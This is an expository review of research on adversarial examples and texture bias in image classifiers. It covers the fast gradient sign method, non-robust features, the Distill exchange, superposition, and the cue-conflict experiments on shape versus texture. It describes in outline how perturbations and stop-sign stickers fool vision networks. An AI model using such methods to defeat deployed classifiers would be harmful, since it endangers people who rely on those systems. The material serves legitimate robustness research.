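A deep network doesn't have a single list of weights, but a program can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which takes one step instead of a long search. With ε at 0.25, a network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white. A single straight step would probably work less well on a very non-linear network, so the method's success is evidence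 for the linear explanation.

The linear account also explains transfer. The effect depends on the direction of the change, not the exact spot where it ends, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε gradually along one such direction and found that the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range, which doesn't fit the idea of tiny pockets. They also tested a linear classifier on digits altered to fool a deep network. When both models got a digit wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time. Combining twelve networks gave little protection, since perturbations computed against the whole group still caused a 91.1% error rate.

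*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a direct test of the linear account. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of images, and their slopes change at the boundaries. That account seems to require that a photograph and its altered copy lie in the same region. In the test they did not, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper's conclusion that this falsifies the account's basic assumption seems too strong, because the slope may change little across many boundaries, and then the sum above still roughly holds. Ilyas and colleagues add that some adversarial examples work even where the linear approximation fails, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

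The sum shows how tiny changes can move a score, but not why training would give weight to patterns that people cannot see. The worked example assumed weights of 0.01.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks give weight to these patterns because the patterns predict the label. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. They then define two quantities, where E stands for the average over the data and δ for a perturbation:

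usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ]

A feature is useful if its usefulness is above zero by some margin, and robustly useful if its robust usefulness is above zero by some margin. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust.

Suppose furriness and a faint grain in the image are equally good at telling cats from frogs, each with a usefulness of 0.5. If the permitted perturbations can shift furriness by at most 0.1, its robust usefulness is at least 0.4. If they can shift the grain by 2 in every image, the grain's robust usefulness is −1.5, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training still rewards both features equally.

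Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations the experimenter permits. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Ilyas and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and usually allowed up to 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is a little over two brightness steps per value.

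### Adversarial training and what it costs

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that a permitted perturbation can cause:

minimise over the weights: E[ highest loss(x + δ, y) over all permitted δ ]

Throughout training, the program alters each image to fool the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version that altered each digit in a single step and counted errors on clean and altered digits equally. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or higher, because such noise rarely changes an image in a way that misleads the network.

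Removing a network's reliance on non-robust features can make it less accurate on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which two classes differ in their average measurements. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a large measurement averages +5 for one class and −5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 5, while a faint one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 0.2 for the large one and 40 for the faint one. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 9% if an attacker can shift the faint measurement by 0.2, enough to turn a typical +0.1 into −0.1. A classifier that ignores the faint measurement is right only 84% of the time, but shifting the large one by 0.2 lowers its accuracy only to 83%.

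For this kind of problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training amounts to treating the measurements as noisier than they are, which reduces the weight on the faint ones most. They also give an example in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so robustness does not always require a loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.25% to 90.83%, and raised it from zero to 70.90% on photographs with perturbations of size 0.5.

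### A training set without fragile features

If fragile features in the data cause the problem, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build such a training set. For each training photograph, they took another photograph at random and changed its pixels until the network's last layer of features had nearly the same values for both. They gave the altered image the first photograph's label. Any feature that the adversarially trained network doesn't use comes from the random photograph, so it has no relation to the label.

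They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set using a standard network instead of the robust one. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test photographs that each network labelled correctly.

| Training | Unaltered | Perturbations of size 0.25 | Perturbations of size 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
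| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, images built with the standard network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The same training method produced a fairly robust network from one set of images and a fragile one from the other, so the data must play a part. But the robust set was made using an adversarially trained network, and it may reflect how that particular network processes images. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained a network with a different design from the original, so the images at least didn't just encode the original network's weights.

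### Training on labels that look wrong

Their other two training sets test whether fragile features are enough by themselves. For one set, they picked a random label for each photograph, perturbed the photograph until a standard network gave it that label, and stored it under that label. A photograph of a cat might go into the set as "truck". To a person, the perturbation is nearly invisible and the labels look random.

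In the set with permuted targets, every class received the label of the next class in the list, so all cats were labeled "deer" and all dogs were labeled "frog".

They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did the same with a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. The results are the percentages of photographs classified correctly.

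| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, permuted targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the subset. The test photographs had no perturbations, which makes the new networks' success more surprising than if they had been tested on more perturbed images of the same kind. A network that had seen the label "deer" only on pictures of cats and other wrong animals could recognise real deer, so the perturbations must have contained something that real photographs of deer also contain.

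If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks. That would not have helped it classify real photographs, where the quirks are unrelated to the label.

The permuted set is the harder test, because the visible animals predict the assigned labels perfectly. A network that learned this visible rule would call every real cat a deer and get almost every answer wrong. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the correct label for 43.7% of photographs and followed the visible rule for only 16.2%. When they instead computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, a network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label for 5.8% and followed the visible rule for 65.5%. This control makes it unlikely that training on wrong labels improves accuracy by itself.

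To study transfer, they also trained five network designs on the permuted set and separately measured how often perturbations computed on the original network fooled ordinary networks of each design. The designs that learned more from the perturbed images were also easier to fool. Five designs are a small sample, but the result is consistent with perturbations transferring because the networks use the same fragile features.

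### Leaks and bugs

The online journal Distill published a set of comments on this work in August 2019, along with replies. One objection was that the new networks might have learned from faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust, since no permitted change can reverse it. If the images are given random labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label. But perturbing each image towards its assigned label shifts the feature by 0.1 in the matching direction, which creates a small correlation that a network could learn from.

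Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on ten features known to be robust. With the random targets, it reached 23.5% on the real CIFAR-10 test photographs, so leakage could explain a good part of the 63.3%. The 23.5% is only a lower bound, because a deep network might extract more. With the permuted targets, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, because the traces are too weak to overcome the visible animals, which point to the wrong label. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the result for the permuted set, and that the random set deserves more caution.

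Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also found a loophole in the definition. The sum of a useful, robust quantity and a useless, fragile one may count as a useful non-robust feature, even though reversing the sum would reverse only the useless part. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that the definition allows this but argued that the permuted experiment rules it out as an explanation. If the perturbations had changed only useless quantities, the new network would have had nothing to learn from except the visible animals with their wrong labels.

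Nakkiran (2019) raised a more basic problem in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and searched for perturbations that made a target network give the wrong label while the ten others still gave the right one:

cost = loss of the target network for the wrong label + average loss of the ten others for the correct label

These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as standard ones. The table compares the two kinds, with no pixel value changed by more than 8/255. The last two columns are for new networks trained on permuted targets.

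| Perturbations | Also fool a new network (%) | Correct labels after training (%) | Labels by the visible rule after training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbed images learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have learned to do from the same images and labels. So some adversarial examples contain nothing useful about the new label, and they are easy to make.

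In the row for standard perturbations, the network followed the visible rule more often than it gave the correct label, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. The results don't conflict, because Nakkiran used larger perturbations and a different limit on them, but whether a network relies more on invisible patterns or visible animals clearly depends on the set-up.

Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile features to learn. Each image was all black or all white with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel value. A neural network was still robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost any test image.

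Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs from a network would not remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer to other networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and calls blind spots specific to one set of weights "adversarial bugs".

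This reading of the exchange seems right. The permuted experiment shows that standard perturbations contain predictive patterns, and Nakkiran's experiment shows that perturbations don't have to contain them. Neither experiment measures how much of a network's vulnerability comes from each source.

### Do other kinds of training use these patterns?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the non-robust features that help networks predict labels also help networks that learn from images without labels. They studied contrastive learning, where a network learns to recognise altered versions of the same image as belonging together; masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use in these settings, while robust and natural features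 carried over well. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

This doesn't contradict the experiments with wrong labels, since a pattern can predict the label "deer" without helping to fill in the missing half of a deer. But ears help with all of these tasks, so this does weaken the suggestion that the patterns are as real as ears or tails and that people just happen not to see them.

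Li and colleagues also trained networks without labels on robust features alone, and found that the networks were mostly not robust. So the robustness gained from the stripped training set may also be limited to training with labels.

The patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are artefacts of a dataset from those entangled with meaningful patterns. For example, a faint texture that looks like noise by itself might normally occur along the edge of a wing. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the researchers computed perturbations for the same image on many networks and averaged them. Much of the apparent noise differed between networks and cancelled out, and in one case a shape like a frog remained. A single perturbation can therefore look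 meaningless partly because noise specific to one network hides any recognisable shape. The paper adds that other factors may also contribute to the errors.

### Features that share directions

Researchers have recently looked for the cause in how networks store features. If each feature had its own value, a layer of 512 values could represent only 512 features. A network can represent more by giving each feature a direction, which is a pattern across all the values, and letting the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. Some overlap is hard to avoid. For example, the convolutional network ResNet-18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 values.

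The cost is interference. When a network reads off one feature, it also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it:

reading of a feature = its own strength + sum of (strength × overlap) over all other features

An ordinary image activates few features, so their overlaps add little to the "speed limit" reading. Suppose 200 other features each overlap with "speed limit" by 0.05. If five of them are active at a strength of 1, the reading rises by 0.25. But a perturbation that activates all 200 at a strength of 0.1 raises it by 1.0, as much as a real speed-limit sign might. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

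Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. Such networks represent more of the features when fewer are active at a time, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition by changing how many were active. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Networks that arranged features in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the pattern of overlaps also matters.

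They could only measure superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that try to rebuild a layer's values from a few active features at a time. Rebuilding should be harder when the layer packs in more features. It was easier for adversarially trained versions, and became easier as their robustness increased. In a layer near the output, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

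Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason for the easier reconstruction, but Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store and packs them less tightly. Less superposition would then be a side effect of robustness instead of its cause. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need to change the packing in a full-sized network without changing what it learns, and Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do that.

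Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, come closer to isolating the mechanism. They trained small networks to identify the class with the most evidence in a list of numbers. The correct answer can be recalculated after any change, so if a perturbation changes the correct class, a network that switches to the new class isn't counted as wrong.

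When the hidden layer had as many values as there were classes, a thousand attacks all failed. With fewer values, the attacks succeeded and closely matched the perturbations that the researchers had calculated from the overlaps. Whether an attack on one network also worked on another depended on whether the two networks had arranged their features alike. If evidence for different classes occurred independently, each network learned its own arrangement and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when the data led both networks to the same arrangement.

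They then trained vision transformers on photographs and narrowed the layer before the class scores. When that layer had only two values to represent the ten classes of CIFAR-10, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The overlaps predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89, which fell to 0.16 when the layer had ten values. Some attacks still succeeded with ten values, so tight packing in that layer can't be necessary for an attack to work. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that every adversarial example needs it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that a formula for the attack doesn't by itself establish that superposition is the source.

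Superposition less easily explains the networks that learned from wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. But if the features that push a cat towards "deer" are unrelated to deer, learning them shouldn't help a network recognise real deer. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar classes in their image classifiers, such as cat and dog, tended to have overlapping directions, and that separately trained networks developed similar overlaps. The interfering features might therefore often be relevant to the label, but nobody has yet repeated the wrong-label experiment while controlling the overlaps.

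None of these explanations has led to a fix. Gorton and Lewis still describe adversarial training as the dominant defence, more than ten years after Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on digits. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats the weakness as a general property of such networks rather than a fault of a few designs.

### What this implies for large stickers

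The stickers on the stop sign changed a few regions a lot, while the perturbations in this research change the whole image slightly, so the explanations don't automatically apply to the stickers. Engstrom and colleagues agree that limited perturbations of this kind are a very small part of what a classifier should withstand, and adversarial training against them doesn't guarantee that a classifier will withstand a sticker.

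In the linear account, a sticker shifts the score in the same way as an invisible change, but it alters fewer values by larger amounts. With weights of 0.01, changing every value in a 32-by-32 colour image by an invisible 1/255 shifts the score by only 0.12. A sticker that covers a tenth of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 in the harmful direction shifts it by about 1.5. The colour at each spot has to match the weights there, so swapping the black and white rectangles or moving them should remove much of the effect. This prediction is uncertain because the slopes at the clean image may not accurately predict the effect of such large changes.

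If useful features are the cause, the stickers should contain something that real speed-limit signs also have. To test this with the wrong-label experiment, researchers could put computed stickers on stop signs, label the photographs "Speed Limit 45", train a new network on them along with the other signs, and see whether it recognises real speed-limit signs. If the stickers instead exploit a bug in one network, the new network should fail, and the stickers shouldn't fool other networks. In some tests, posters and patches misled networks they were not computed for. This is evidence against a pure bug, although some of that transfer may come from covering part of the sign.

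If interference from superposition causes the error, the stickers should weakly activate many features that have little to do with speed limits. Researchers could check this by using sparse autoencoders to count the active features with and without the stickers. If the count hardly changed and a few features for black and white lettering became strongly active, interference would not be needed to explain the error.

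## A cat shape with elephant skin

Training also rewards features, such as texture, that people can see but mostly disregard when they name an object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They gave them to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet.

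The usual explanation of these networks was that early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. If that were right, a network should label a cat-shaped picture "cat" whatever its surface texture.

### Mixing a shape with a texture

The group started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For animals, the textures were close-ups of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no typical surface, so for these the group used pictures filled with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, because a network's response to a cat with elephant skin is only informative if the network can recognise elephant skin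 by itself.

A technique called style transfer combined the pictures. It adjusts the pixels of an image so that a trained network's features at each place resemble those for the cat photograph, which preserves the layout. It also makes the features' overall statistics, such as which features tend to occur together anywhere in the image, resemble those for the elephant skin. The resulting cat has the texture of elephant skin, which also fills the background.

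The image set had five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 in total. The analysis left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, labeled one cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 0.64. Its next two labels were a lemur and a black swan.

Ten people classified all 1,280 images, seeing each one only briefly. They were asked to click on the category they saw and told that no answer was right or wrong. The study's nine experiments included 97 observers and 48,560 trials in total, but the best-known result for humans comes from these ten people.

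### Counting the answers

Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a later experiment in which a ResNet-50 labelled 11.7% of the mixed images by shape and 48.4% by texture. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, and the calculation left out the other 39.9% of its answers.

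In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks' shape biases were much lower, at 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias. A similar network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also favoured texture, so the result wasn't limited to ImageNet.

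The group had also tested black silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised much better than the networks did. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on these pictures because everything about them is unfamiliar. The group relied most on the mixed images because they look more like photographs.

### Small patches are nearly enough

Training does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape if small details are enough to identify it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well small details alone can classify images. They modified ResNet-50 to score every label from each small image patch separately and then average the scores over all patches. The resulting network, called a BagNet, does not use the patches' positions. Five unconnected wheels would give it more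 evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

A BagNet that used patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each less than 1% of the image, was as accurate as AlexNet. Its mistakes are often easy to understand from the patches. It treated the keys of a typewriter as evidence for a handheld computer, and the green edge of a sliced cucumber helped lead it to label a picture of a cleaver as a "Granny Smith" apple. It identified the tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

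BagNets can classify images from small patches alone, but an ordinary network might still use something else. To test this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs, roughly preserving the local features VGG-16 computes but destroying the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people struggled with many of the scrambled images. In another test, they covered several parts of an image, first one at a time and then together. For a BagNet, the combined effect on the score must equal the sum of the separate effects. That was nearly true of VGG-16 when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks. VGG-16 also had the lowest shape bias of the four networks, so the patch explanation probably fits it better than it fits the others.

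### Repainted photographs

If networks use texture because it predicts the labels in ImageNet, they should stop when it no longer does. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but its fur might turn into brushstrokes. The researchers had made the test images with a different style-transfer method, so a network couldn't succeed just by getting used to one method.

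The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of photographs for which the correct label is among the network's five highest scores.

| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary photographs | Trained and tested on repainted photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

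The BagNets lost far more accuracy than the full network, so the repainting had removed most of the information about the object in small patches. After training on the repainted photographs, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% on the mixed images, up from 22%. The network's design hadn't changed, so convolution doesn't force a network to rely on texture.

The retrained network also reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% on repainted ones. The difference suggests that shape is the more general cue, but some of the 82.6% may come from earlier training, because the network had already been trained on ImageNet before it was trained on repainted photographs.

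Geirhos and colleagues suggested that a reliance on shape also explains why people cope so well with noise and bad weather. Their retrained network withstood most of the distortions in their own tests better than an ordinary network. But on a standard set of 15 corruptions, including blur, snow and fog, its error score was 77.3, no better than the ordinary network's 76.7. A network trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs scored 69.3. More varied training may therefore account for much of the benefit.

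### Crops, colours and noise

Repainting the training images is an artificial fix, and it doesn't explain what in ordinary training causes the preference for texture. Hermann and colleagues first checked whether shape is harder to learn. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. One set had large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little Ts. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

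They then looked at cropping. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges that piece. A piece that small often shows plenty of a dog's fur but no recognisable outline. With crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Altering the colours and adding blur and noise helped further. These changes damage texture more than shape and resemble the variations in light and focus that people experience. Each row below adds one change to those above it.

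| Training | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Altered colours | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| More of the images altered | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
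| Three times as much training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The network's design mattered much less. Replacing every convolution with attention, which combines information from across the image, left the shape bias at about 20%. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 20.3%.

The texture-biased networks also retained shape information. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the values in a late layer of the ResNet-50 with centre crops, and it identified the shape in 66.2% of the mixed images, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The network itself gave the shape as its answer for only about 16%, so its last steps made little use of that information.

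### How much texture is in the picture

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether this imbalance affects the result. When they replaced the textured background of the mixed images with white, the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3% without any retraining. When they also halved the size of the object, it rose to 87.7%. Halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured area, which shifts the balance further towards shape.

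The network gave either the shape or the texture for 65.8% of the original images and 66.3% of those with a white background, so discarded answers can't explain the jump. Its shape answers rose from about 14% of all images to about 44%.

Other groups found the same effect in more models. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), shape bias increased in every model as the background texture faded. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports consistent and substantial increases across 86 networks. In that study, training on repainted photographs raised the score about as much as removing the background did for ordinary networks. Some of the famous rise from 22% to 81% may thus reflect a network learning to ignore textured backgrounds rather than learning more about shape.

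The white backgrounds show that a network's preference for shape or texture depends on how much of each the picture contains. But people also saw the original images, with their textured backgrounds, and still went by shape, so people and networks still differ on identical pictures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise more fundamental objections to the mixed images. The "texture" often contains pieces of shape, such as the hands of a clock or the legs of a chair. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on small silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. And a forced choice between two cues shows which has more influence when they conflict, but not necessarily which one a network depends on in ordinary photographs.

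Their alternative is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy survives. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and four alterations:

- They cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up the overall shape.
- They did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shape, such as an ear or a handle.
- They smoothed the surfaces with a filter that spares strong edges, which weakens texture.
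- They removed the colour.

Twenty people saw images flashed briefly and answered by clicking on words instead of icons. The table shows people's and networks' accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of their accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
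| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. Newer training more than doubled the 28% without changing the network's design, and CLIP came within a percentage point of people. But two recent networks, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept only 24% and 22%.

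The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the alterations differ in strength. By the group's measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of its shape. A network that depended equally on texture and shape would still lose more from the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that the edges of the tiles may also cause errors.

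Comparisons within a column don't have this problem, since people and networks received the same alteration. The standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did in all four columns. With smoothed texture, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the network lost 20%, so these results don't fully support the title's claim that such networks "are not biased towards texture".

The large drop also fits the patch experiments quite well. A 6-by-6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into tiles about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely inside one tile and stay intact. With a 3-by-3 grid, about 43% do. A network that added up evidence from 33-pixel patches should therefore do tolerably on the coarse shuffle and very badly on the fine one, as the standard ResNet-50 did.

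### Images that are hard to read

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can recognise the cues in the original mixed images. They asked 88 participants to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many images seemed hard for both people and networks.

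This affects how to interpret the 95.9% figure. If a person can make out a cat but can't tell what the grey wrinkles are, "cat" is the only sensible answer, and it reveals little about which cue the person would choose if both were clear. The networks, by contrast, had more trouble identifying shape than texture. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks gave the correct shape for 4% of images on average and the correct texture for 21%. With a restricted list of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. The group criticises the short list for distorting the networks' answers, and it clearly does. But the averages correspond to a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one, so this particular flaw makes the networks' preference for texture look weaker than it is.

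Shape bias can also mislead because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%. Hermann and colleagues, for example, trained one ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated and compared it with one trained on labels. The rotation network had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the other, but its shape answers were only slightly higher, at 14.2% compared with 13.5%. Most of the difference came from its lower share of texture answers, 29.8% compared with 48.2%. In the table of crops and colours, by contrast, shape answers more than tripled, so that improvement was genuine.

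Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images that separate the cues. Ten classes, including clock and hourglass, supply shapes, and ten others, including strawberry and brain coral, supply textures. They score each cue by the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking:

sensitivity to a cue = average over images of (1 / rank of the correct label)

A correct label scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if ranked second and 0.01 if ranked hundredth. The standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images but 0.49 on the new ones, an almost even balance between texture and shape. When the group compressed networks by storing their numbers less precisely, shape preference rose on the old images, but sensitivity to both shape and texture fell on the new ones.

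Human agreement on the new images was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, so they are easier to read. But the group chose classes that one cue identifies well and made sure networks could recognise them, which biases the result towards balance. The cues also no longer compete within a single picture. A score of 0.49 means the network can use either cue when that cue is clear. It doesn't show which cue the network would follow if a clear clock shape were covered in clear strawberry skin.

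One of Kim and colleagues' checks is also debatable. Adversarial training made networks favour shape on the old images, and the group counts this as an error of the test because such training isn't aimed at shape. But if adversarial training makes networks drop fragile fine patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, a shift towards shape would be unsurprising.

### A defence of texture bias

The original authors do not seem to have published a direct reply to either critique, but Ali Kayyam of the chip company BrainChip has defended their work. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) accepts that textured backgrounds distort the mixed images, but objects that removing cues leaves traces of them. Kayyam trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel images of striped squares and dotted circles, which could be told apart by either shape or texture. When Kayyam swapped the textures in the test images,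 the networks classified them by texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so both kinds of test agreed.

Kayyam's experiment only weakly supports the conclusion that the preference lies in convolution itself and that more data won't remove it. The networks trained for only ten passes on 5,000 simple images, without the altered colours and crops that had made a large difference to ResNet-50. Texture alone also beat shape alone in a vision transformer and in a plain network with no convolution, which suggests a cause that all these designs share. Wolff and Wolff had trained a convolutional network on simple coloured, patterned and outlined shapes, and found no preference for any type of cue once each covered a similar number of pixels.

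### Newer models

On the original mixed images, newer models are closer to people, but a clear gap remains. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), which Geirhos co-authored, found shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8% when vision-language models answered a multiple-choice question. CLIP, whose image network many of them use, had about 60%. Different prompts moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. The only models the study lists at human level are image generators that other researchers had turned into classifiers.

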